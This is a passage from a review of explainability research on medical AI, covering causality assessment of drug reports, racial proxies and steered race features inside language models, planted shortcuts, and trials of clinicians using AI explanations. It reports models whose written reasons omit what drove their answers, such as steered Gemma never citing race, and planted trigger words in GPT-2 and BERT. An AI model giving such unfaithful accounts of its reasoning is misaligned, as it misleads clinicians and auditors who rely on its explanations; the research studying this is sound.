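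The researchers also checked whether the models cited the same clinical evidence as the experts. On the Naranjo scale's question about restarting the drug, the best model did so for 82.7% of the reports. Agreement was lower on timing, other causes and objective evidence, which require more judgement. The prompt told the model how to reason if restart data were "not available", so it could do well on the restart question partly by repeating its instructions. The researchers found that models often repeated the prompt and gave confident answers when the experts chose "unknown".

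This tests only plausibility, as does a comparison with coders' evidence spans. The two experts whose answers serve as the standard also agreed on every question in every report, which is unusual. In an FDA study that Ball and colleagues describe, three reviewers judged whether the drug was at least a possible cause, and all three agreed on only 61% of the reports.

In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) increased agreement with experts from 45.0% to 72.0% by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. If both figures come from the same reports, at least 27% of the final categories changed for a reason unrelated to the patients. A written rationale would be unlikely to include that reason.

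Lopez and colleagues divided the work among four language-model agents with separate instructions. One searches for scientific papers, another checks the drug's label, a third looks for objective evidence, and the last assesses the timing and other possible causes. In October 2026, the researchers reported results for 215 FAERS reports containing 1,562 drug-event pairs. The final category matched the experts' for 79.4% of the pairs, whereas always answering "doubtful" would have matched 55.5%. The table gives the results for the questions that matter most in the rash report. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

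| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event follow the drug? | 96.8% | 0.49 |
| Did it improve after stopping? | 100% | 1.00 |
| Did it return after restarting? | 100% | Cannot be calculated |
| Could something else have caused it? | 85.4% | 0.27 |
| Is there objective evidence? | 96.8% | 0.92 |

The perfect scores are weak evidence of the agents' ability, because both sides nearly always gave a zero for missing information. Only 16 of the 1,562 pairs earned a point for improvement after stopping the drug, and none earned or lost points for restarting it. The high agreement on timing probably has the same cause, because the reports rarely included treatment dates. The researchers had generated the narratives from database fields with a template, so the agents were not tested on the free text that makes real reports informative and difficult.

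The agents wrote rationales, and a junior assessor read them and chose the scores. A junior assessor had drafted the expert answers, which a senior colleague then reviewed. If the same person did both, some of the agreement between the scores and the expert answers may reflect that person's habits.

A rationale can be reasonable in general without showing anything about a particular patient. The objective-evidence agent, for example, classifies each event term as a sign that others can observe or a symptom that only the patient feels. Because rashes are observable, it would count a patient's rash as objective evidence even if no doctor had seen it.

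In another part of the study, a model also received the scores that experts had given to similar cases. On 60 pairs chosen because the original scores had disagreed with the experts', agreement on objective evidence rose from 18.3% to 100%. The similar cases came from the same collection, and the researchers could not trace the saved scores back to the original runs. The model might cite the patient's rash in its rationale but base its score on the experts' scores for other rashes. Rerunning the model with those scores changed would reveal this.

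Lopez and colleagues praise the rationales as reviewable, but they don't report a faithfulness test, and neither do the two Heckmann teams. CIOMS suggests that organisations require such tests before adding a model's rationales to the records that inspectors examine.

### What FDA reviewers accepted

FDA's experience suggests that reviewers accept a model more readily when they can check its output. Ball and colleagues compare a program that finds duplicate reports with models that classify reports by causality. The duplicate finder compares many of the same details reviewers check by hand, and a display shows which clinical features led it to match two reports. Reviewers tried it for six months, and most said they were likely to use it. One wrote that it "identified duplicates I would have missed".

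Reviewers were much more sceptical of the causality models. They objected that a model used features they would not use themselves and ignored outside knowledge, such as what the patient's other drugs can cause. They also wanted to see the components of its assessment, not just the final category. Ball and colleagues point out that nobody has fully described how reviewers combine the evidence, so there is no complete standard for checking a model's reasoning.

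Some of these objections concern plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a faithful explanation may well reveal odd features. Ball and colleagues report reviewers' opinions of the tools but do not describe testing whether the displayed features drove the outputs.

In an example from CIOMS, a statistical program ranked two Norwegian reports as the most likely duplicates in a database, although the ages and dates differed slightly and the reactions had different names. Its output showed that the score came mainly from both reports listing the same six drugs, which doctors rarely prescribe together. The Norwegian regulator confirmed that two doctors at the same hospital had reported the same incident. Human assessors had underestimated how unlikely such a match was, and the explanation gave them a reason they could check.

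### Would sampling protect patients better?

Millions of reports arrive each year, so nobody can read an explanation for every decision. A company could instead have experts check a random sample and measure how often the model is wrong. Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, propose judging models by the consequences of their errors, which matters when serious cases are rare and missing one is worse than a false alarm.

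Suppose a model sets aside 900,000 reports as not serious, but 900 of them are serious. A random sample of 1,000 of these reports has a 37% chance of containing none of the serious ones, and a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance. Reading 3,000 reports is feasible, and finding no serious ones would be good evidence that fewer than one in a thousand of the reports set aside are serious, whereas reading 3,000 of the model's explanations would not provide that evidence.

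For some tasks, a low error rate is enough without an explanation. CIOMS gives the examples of machine translation and a model that finds patients' names so that staff can remove them. A person can see whether a highlighted word is a name without knowing why the model chose it. The number of names the model misses matters most.

But a low overall error rate can hide a concentration of errors. In the example, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three of the 900 missed cases, too few to show whether most of the 900 involved the same medicine. If they did, the model could miss almost all reports of a new reaction to that medicine. Explanations can help find such a pattern, as LIME did with the medicines sold without a prescription. Sampling each type of drug separately could also find it, and would not depend on the explanations being faithful.

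Checking a sample of the model's answers also requires correct answers to compare them with. Experts can usually establish whether two reports describe the same patient or whether someone went to hospital. They often disagree about whether a drug caused a rash, so an "error rate" for causality depends partly on which experts the company asked. An assessor who disagrees with a model about amoxicillin needs to know whether the model used the throat infection in its assessment, and an error rate calculated from other reports cannot show that.

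## Can explanations reveal where a model's bias comes from?

Suppose an auditor finds that a network recommends strong pain relief less often for Black patients than for white patients with similar injuries. The auditor might first ask whether the recommendation changes when only the patient's race changes. The auditor could separately ask which words in the note, or which features inside the network, produce the effect. The network could have learned the bias from the way nurses wrote the notes, from the past prescriptions that served as correct answers (the labels), or from the training process itself.

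Changing the race stated in a note and rerunning the network shows whether stated race affects the output. Saliency methods, ablation and tools that look inside the network can help find what produces the effect. None of these methods shows where the bias came from. If the network relies on the word "difficult", a highlight on that word looks the same whether nurses used it more often about Black patients, doctors prescribed less to patients described that way, or training exaggerated a weak pattern. Finding the origin requires examining the training data, or changing it and retraining the network.

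### Words that give away a patient's race

Deleting mentions of race from the notes does not stop a network from using race, because other words can serve as proxies. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Write It Like You See It*, using nurses' notes about 28,032 patients in MIMIC and 29,807 at Columbia University's medical center. They deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", then trained models to tell Black patients from white ones. The best model had an AUC of 0.83 on MIMIC and 0.78 on the Columbia notes. An earlier attempt on MIMIC reached only 0.62, but it grouped all non-white patients together.

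Some clues were medical. Sickle cell disease and asthma are more common among Black patients, so their notes mention these conditions more often. Other clues depended on what nurses noticed or chose to write. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, although Black patients bruise too. The researchers worry that nurses may be missing skin damage on darker skin. Among married women in MIMIC, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. In one example, adding a line that called the family "loving and caring" switched a model's prediction from Black to white. After the researchers deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC on MIMIC was still 0.73.

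A model that can infer race can also reproduce a bias in its labels. Adam and colleagues took the notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults, randomly assigned half of them a condition that needed treatment, and simulated treatment decisions that favoured white patients. A linear model trained on the notes, with race deleted, learned part of the bias. A gap of 10 percentage points between the groups' treatment rates led to a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10 points.

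The researchers knew where this bias came from because they had introduced it. An auditor with only the finished model might see "bruising" and "husband" highlighted. Even if those highlights were faithful to the model, few people would recognise the words as signs of race.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten notes with race deleted. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. The researchers had chosen four notes that their model classified correctly, four that it misclassified and two for which its predictions were uncertain, so the model did no better than chance on these notes either. This weakens their conclusion that models can identify race where experts cannot, but the survey does support the narrower point that a doctor reading such a note is unlikely to notice which words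 convey race.

### A feature for race inside a language model

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) instead looked for representations of race inside the network. They studied two versions of Gemma 2, Google's open language model, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

Each layer of the model produces a vector, h, for every token. The individual numbers in h are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites h as a longer list of features, z, and then rebuilds h from them:

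ĥ = W·z + b

In one common version, training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

(squared distance between h and ĥ) + λ × (sum of the features in z)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most features to zero, so only a few are active for any token and each tends to represent one concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that developers usually name a feature by asking another language model what the passages that activate it have in common.

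Ahsan and Wallace used ready-made autoencoders with about 16,000 features and found that some of the features' published names did not suit clinical text. For example, a feature named "vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements. So they had a larger language model rename the features using discharge summaries.

Next, they took one MIMIC-III discharge summary for each adult who identified as Black or white and recorded each feature's highest value in it. They then trained a linear model to predict race from these values. In both versions of Gemma, the most predictive feature represented mentions of African-American ethnicity. By itself, it predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller version and 0.72 in the larger, although only 4.3% of the summaries stated the patient's race.

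The 4.3% of summaries that state the patient's race may account for more of the feature's AUC than their small number suggests. Suppose one patient in ten was Black, roughly the proportion in Adam and colleagues' MIMIC data, and every statement of race was in a Black patient's summary. Then 43% of Black patients' summaries would state their race, and a program that only detected these statements would have an AUC of about 0.7. The real percentage is probably lower, but the AUC alone cannot prove that the feature picks up indirect clues.

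The passages that activated the feature most strongly are better evidence. Some mentioned conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as preterm labor. Others mentioned cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds or an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

### Strengthening the feature

A feature can be active without affecting the output. To test for an effect, Ahsan and Wallace increased the race feature while the model was running, a technique called steering:

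new z_r = z_r + α × z_max

new h = W·(new z) + b

Here z_r is the race feature, z_max is the highest value of any feature in z, and α sets the strength of the change. The other features stay the same. For example, if z_max were 200 and α were 0.03, the setting for the smaller model, the race feature would rise by 6. The model then continues its computation from the new h.

The researchers gave the models accounts of 500 hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

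These effects are very large, but they don't measure how much race matters in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace chose α using 100 other accounts, looking for a strength that produced many "yes" answers without degrading the text, so the results show how much the feature can change the model's answers. The comparison with white patients is also imperfect. They could not find a feature in the same layers that responded only to white as a race, so they used features from later layers.

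The result is also harder to interpret because the feature responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration as well as to race, so strengthening it may suggest violence to the model directly. Writing "African-American" into the same accounts would have better isolated the effect of race, but the researchers ran that test only on other tasks.

The prompt also asked for the patient's race and the reasons for the answer. After steering, the smaller model described every patient as Black and the larger model described 78% of them as Black, but neither mentioned race in its reasons. In one case, the smaller model cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. A nurse who read these reasons would not suspect that a feature for race had changed the answer.

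### Removing the feature or swapping the patient's race

If the feature carries a bias, setting it to zero should reduce that bias. Doing this reduced the bias when the models wrote short descriptions of fictional patients. The table gives the share of these patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to avoid stereotypes | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
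| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature was much less effective when the models judged a particular patient. Ahsan and Wallace tested this with two versions of each case, identical except that one described the patient as Black and the other as white. In three tasks, the models read an account of a real hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition. In the fourth, they decided whether to offer pain medication to invented patients who all needed it.

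The gap in the next table is the log-odds of "yes" for the Black version minus the log-odds for the white version. The last column shows how much of the gap disappeared when the researchers zeroed every feature they had linked to race or ethnicity (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger).

| Task | Model | Gap after swapping race | Reduction from removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | None |
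| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | None |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | None |

All five gaps were statistically significant. For a model evenly balanced between "yes" and "no", a gap of 0.51 would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 62%, and a gap of 0.15 would raise it to 54%. On pain medication, the smaller model slightly favoured Black patients and the larger one white patients.

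The swap test detected an effect of race in every task, but the features labeled as race accounted for little of it. Removing race features from five layers at once did not help either. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks the model may spread race across many features and mix it with clinical concepts. Prompting the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tasks, though it overcorrected on cocaine abuse.

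Swapping race is also far easier, since anyone who can run the model can do it without access to its internal values. But it tests only the effect of race stated in the note, and about 96% of the discharge summaries did not state it. A model could pass the test and still treat patients differently because of words such as "bruising" or "husband". Swapping a patient's sex is harder, because the change affects every pronoun and may make parts of the history impossible.

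The autoencoder added a list of associations that nobody had specified in advance, including incarceration and the police. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts in this way, and that simpler methods often do better at detecting or changing a known one. In one evaluation they describe, classifiers built on an autoencoder's features did no better across 113 tasks than classifiers built on the model's original vectors.

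Peng and colleagues also point out that once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can test the concept directly in the text without using the feature. An auditor could delete the line "one other son who is currently incarcerated" from a patient's note and see whether the predicted risk of belligerence falls. This would extend swap tests, which change a patient's stated race, to proxies for race.

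A similar search is possible without looking inside the model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated system in which a language model proposes factors that might affect a decision. The system then varies each factor in the input and keeps those that change the decision but rarely appear in the written reasoning. It can find only factors that the language model proposes, and "bruising" as a sign of race might not be among them. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), which looks at individual neurons, also reports that models spread demographic information across many units, so an auditor should not expect to find a single unit for race.

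### Can saliency find a shortcut that nobody suspects?

A shortcut is a clue that helps a model predict correctly on the training data but has no proper connection to the task, such as the diabetes clinic's template phrase. Researchers can test whether saliency methods find shortcuts by planting one in the training data and checking if the methods highlight it.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) took collections of film reviews and online comments and added examples in which artificial marker words determined the label. Networks trained on the mixture were almost always right on new examples of this kind, while networks trained only on the original texts were right half the time, so the first group must have been using the markers. The table shows how often each method ranked the markers highest for film reviews. In the harder version, two markers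 determined the label only when both were present. For integrated gradients and LIME, the table shows results from one of their better settings.

| Method | BERT, one marker | BERT, two markers | LSTM, one marker | LSTM, two markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
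| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The best method for BERT was mediocre for the LSTM once the shortcut needed two words. Settings also mattered, since integrated gradients with a different baseline ranked the single marker first in BERT only 28% of the time. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of shortcut to expect would have trouble choosing a method.

Even a perfect ranking helps only if somebody recognises the shortcut. That is harder when the shortcut is an ordinary word, such as "husband" in a nurse's note, than when it is an odd marker, such as "#0" in a film review. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem by training image networks to rely on a hospital tag in X-rays, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Saliency maps usually highlighted the tag when the researchers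 knew about it and chose images that contained it. On images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong, and the blur was hard to detect in any case.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a network that identified dog breeds. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. Among people who weren't warned, the median rating for a faulty network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations lowered confidence but didn't lead people to reject the network. Among those who were warned, only people who saw scores for named concepts, including the shortcut itself, clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

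Saliency maps also produce false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps often highlighted the hospital tag even when the network did not rely on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this more directly by adding a watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another with it on half of each, and a third without it. The first group learned the shortcut, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer distinguished dogs from cats. But five saliency methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups. The watermark's presence in the picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the highlighting, while its role in training explained at most 3%.

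These methods may highlight sharp edges in pictures, so the result may not apply to words. Bastings and colleagues scored only networks that had learned the shortcut, so their work cannot settle the question. If a method highlighted "incarcerated", we would still need to delete the word and check whether the model's prediction changed.

Tracing a known shortcut through the network can be more productive. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name in negative film reviews and another's in positive ones, using about 0.3% of the training set. When they put the name from the negative reviews into positive ones, the accuracy of GPT-2, an early language model, fell from 84% to 54%. They traced the effect to a few attention heads in late layers, which responded to the name and pushed the model towards a label. Switching these heads off reduced the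 average loss of accuracy from 30 percentage points to 6 and hardly affected results on ordinary reviews.

Eshuijs and colleagues then scored words by the information these heads read from them. The scores separated the planted names from random ones about as well as LIME's did, with one run of the model instead of 3,000. But the researchers knew which names to look for, and an actor's name is much easier to isolate than race, which Ahsan and Wallace could not remove by switching off a few features.

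### Did the bias come from the notes or from training?

A June 2026 audit claims to answer this question for ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT with further training on MIMIC-III notes. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, took 98 sentences from the notes and inserted descriptions such as "black female" or "white male". Soetan then hid one word in each sentence and recorded the probability that ClinicalBERT gave to words such as "refused", "agitated" and "requested". The audit compares two differences:

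model difference = probability of the word for a group − its probability for white men

notes difference = rate of the word in the group's notes − its rate in white patients' notes

Soetan compares two differences between patient groups: how often a word appears in their notes, and how probable a model considers the word for each group. If the differences have opposite signs, Soetan counts the result as bias amplified by the model, and if they have the same sign, as the model reflecting its data. For example, "refused" appeared at a rate of 15.38 in Black patients' notes and 7.75 in white patients' notes, but ClinicalBERT gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Of 32 significant results, 21 (65.6%) contradicted the notes in this way, and Soetan concludes that the bias comes mainly from the model and not from its training data.

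The design does not support this conclusion. Amplification normally means making an existing difference larger. Under Soetan's rule, a model counts as amplifying a difference only if it reverses that difference, so a model that turned a twofold difference in the notes into a tenfold one would count as reflecting its data.

The two differences also measure different things. The rates in the notes depend on the race recorded in the hospital's database, whereas ClinicalBERT was trained on the text of the notes without that record. Few notes state race, but the model could have learned its associations from those few. Soetan acknowledges that the rates ignore context and that the inserted descriptions may be rare in MIMIC. ClinicalBERT could also have learned associations from the general text used to train BERT, before any training on clinical notes. Running the same sentences through the original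 BERT would help test this.

The samples also appear to be tiny. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76, so a single occurrence of a word must add 4.76. If the rates are per 10,000 words, as Soetan states, all the Asian patients' notes together contained about 2,100 words. (The figures would also fit percentages of 21 notes.)

Soetan's tables list only 17 significant results, not 32. One of them compares white women with white men, for whom the audit gives no separate rates. Applying Soetan's rule to the other 16 gives 13 contradictions, an even higher share than the audit reports. But seven of the 13 would disappear if a single word had appeared one more or one fewer time in one group's notes. For example, the rate for "agitated" was 4.62 in Black patients' notes, apparently from six occurrences, and 4.38 in white patients' notes. With five occurrences, the rate for Black patients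 would have been 3.85, and two contradictions would have become reflections.

The audit provides evidence that ClinicalBERT's word predictions change with a patient's stated race and sex, as a swap test would show. It does not show that training created the bias or, as Soetan suggests, that more balanced notes would fail to reduce it.

Another approach is to look for the training documents behind a biased output. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that a single training example rarely explains a bias clearly. For most biased prompts, the cause is probably spread over many examples. The methods for estimating a document's influence are also uncertain. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever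 method supports a preferred claim. Neither paper focuses on clinical notes, where thousands of small differences in wording could add up to a bias that no single note caused.

Changing the data and retraining the model is more direct. In the pain relief example, the developer could ask a panel of doctors to decide, without knowing the patients' race, who should have received strong medication, and then train the same network on the same notes with the new decisions. If the gap between Black and white patients disappeared, the old prescriptions were probably the main cause. If it remained, the developer would have to examine the notes, because the panel would have read them too and could have repeated any bias in how nurses described pain. A hospital that bought the finished network could not run this test, but it could still swap the patient's race and measure the gap.

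## Do explanations improve the decisions people make?

An auditor can use an explanation to look for faults in a model, but doctors and coders need it to help with the case in front of them. To test whether it helps, researchers measure four outcomes: how much people trust the model, how fast they work, how often they are right when the model is right, and how often they are right when it is wrong. Many studies report only one or two of these, although an explanation can improve the first three and make the last one worse.

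### One hundred cases

Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether each of 100 patients has sepsis, and 80 of its answers are right. A doctor who rejects an answer gives the opposite one, which causes an error if the model was right and corrects one if it was wrong. The table compares three hypothetical doctors.

| Doctor | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
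|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the answer | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Finds the explanations persuasive | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Uses the explanations to check the answer | 68 | 16 | 84 |

Explanations raise average accuracy in both cases, but the persuaded doctor catches only 4 of the model's 20 errors instead of 12. That doctor also does worse than the model alone, which gets 80 right. If a study reported only average accuracy, both kinds of explanation would look successful.

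The persuaded doctor's gain also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose another hospital uses the same model on different patients, and it is right for only 50 out of 100. If the doctors follow right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the one who sees only the answer makes 65 correct decisions and the persuaded one makes 55. At these rates, persuasion helps only if the model is right more than two thirds of the time.

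### Physicians given wrong advice

Physicians can be misled by a language model even after training in how to use one critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

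The physicians who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the preferred diagnosis must have been right about 29 percentage points less often in those cases.

This is good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but it can't show whether explanations increase or reduce that harm, because both groups received the same kind of recommendation. To find out, researchers must keep the advice the same and vary the explanation.

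### A language model's reasoning in radiology

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a description of about 55 words and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

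The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, beating the group without AI by 12.2 percentage points and the group that saw only the diagnosis by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians notice and correct a model's errors.

The table shows how often the radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first one if it listed several. The ranges include cases with correct explanations and cases with incorrect ones.

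| What GPT-4 supplied | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis much less often when shown the reasoning than when shown the list, but no less often than when shown the plain diagnosis. The reasoning's advantage over the plain diagnosis seems to come instead from radiologists accepting right diagnoses somewhat more often, and from GPT-4 being right in about one more case in 20 when it wrote out its reasoning, which helped anyone who followed it.

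The researchers tried to account for this difference in two ways, and the results conflicted. A regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct still showed a benefit from the reasoning. But the reasoning had no significant effect when they compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. They note that this comparison leaves out cases in which the AI's help may have mattered most.

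Radiologists do not seem to have checked the reasoning closely. They accepted 90.8% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning was also correct and 94.0% when the reasoning was faulty. They also found the AI about equally helpful in all three formats, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the danger of the five-item list.

Explanations also added little in two studies that did not use clinical text. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a saliency map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment with 121 participants. They detected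 10% of the infections with a standard clinical rule and 60% to 62% with a model, whether they saw an explanation (the features behind each prediction or similar cases) or only the model's performance characteristics.

### Are experts harder to mislead?

The largest experiment on this question used photographs of skin, though some of the explanations were written. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. A neural network gave each person ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with the AI's help.

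| Shown with the prediction | Network right | Network wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These people behaved like the persuaded doctor. The types of explanation that raised the average most also did the most harm when the network was wrong. The overall differences between the types were not significant, but people's performance fell significantly more between right and wrong predictions when they had a written explanation than when they had a confidence score. On these figures, the written explanation is better than the confidence score only if the network is right in more than about 58% of cases.

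A different model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations to fit the network's prediction, so they could not have been a reliable account of the network's reasons. When the network mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a standard sign of melanoma. Low-quality explanations also persuaded people when the prediction was right.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not significant. Wrong predictions hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, and the researchers conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. In Zewe's account of the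 study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training.

That may be true of some of them, but physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A doctor who would have missed the diagnosis anyway scores no worse after adopting the network's wrong one. Low accuracy also weakens the study's measure of deference, which counts physicians as deferential if they got every case wrong that the network got wrong. Each physician had two or three such cases. A physician who ignored the network and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would still count as deferential about three times in four.

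Wrong AI suggestions made even experienced radiologists much less accurate at reading mammograms in one experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. This experiment did not test explanations, but Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that image explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

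Written explanations clearly helped the primary care physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the written explanations, and the improvement held even when the network was wrong. This matters because a doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can ask for a second opinion. For members of the public, however, the written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the network was wrong.

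Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first. But final accuracy was about the same in either order. Spitzer and colleagues cite research showing that suggestions improve accuracy more when doctors have not yet formed a hypothesis, which favours early advice. These findings are compatible, since early advice probably has more influence whether it is right or wrong.

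### Why more trust is not a benefit in itself

Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, tested whether explanations make doctors more willing to accept advice. Their 63 surgeons and physicians decided on blood products for patients about to have surgery, a task that did not involve reading notes. The doctors made each decision before and after seeing a tool's recommendation, which came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and a clinical explanation in plain language. The researchers calculated

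weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (recommendation − first decision)

For example, a doctor who planned to order two units of blood, saw a recommendation of six and ordered five would score 3/4, or 0.75. Among senior doctors, the average score was 0.34 with the recommendation alone, 0.57 with the chart and 0.73 with the plain-language explanation. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings also rose.

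Plain-language explanations were evidently better than a SHAP chart at getting doctors to change their minds. But the measure doesn't show whether the change was right, since a score of 0.75 is good if the patient needs six units and bad if the patient needs two. Xiao and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as showing that natural-language explanations are better than SHAP "for clinical decision-making".

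Other studies also measure trust rather than decisions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a model that reads heartbeats. The systematic review of medical imaging rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps highly for trust and clarity, but a survey of opinions cannot show whether they would have made better decisions. Another found that people most trusted explanations that showed how a different image would have changed the prediction, but its 118 participants were not experts.

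Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, expect greater trust in deep learning to make care faster and better. There is good reason to take this seriously, because doctors sometimes reject advice that is better than their own judgement. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 studies which also found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. If the model is much better than the doctor, even an explanation that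 only persuades the doctor to follow its advice will help patients on average.

However, this is an argument for trusting a model that has proved accurate on similar patients. A persuasive explanation can raise trust in a bad model just as easily. In the 100-case example, persuasion led to eight more correct decisions at one hospital and ten fewer at the other. Telling doctors how often the model is right on patients like theirs would raise their trust in good models and lower it in bad ones. In the strep throat experiment, people who saw the model's performance characteristics detected about as many infections as those who saw explanations of each case.

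### Explanations that speed up checking

A more modest use of an explanation is to help someone check the model's output faster, as highlighted evidence does for billing codes. An explanation can do this without being faithful or increasing the person's trust in the model.

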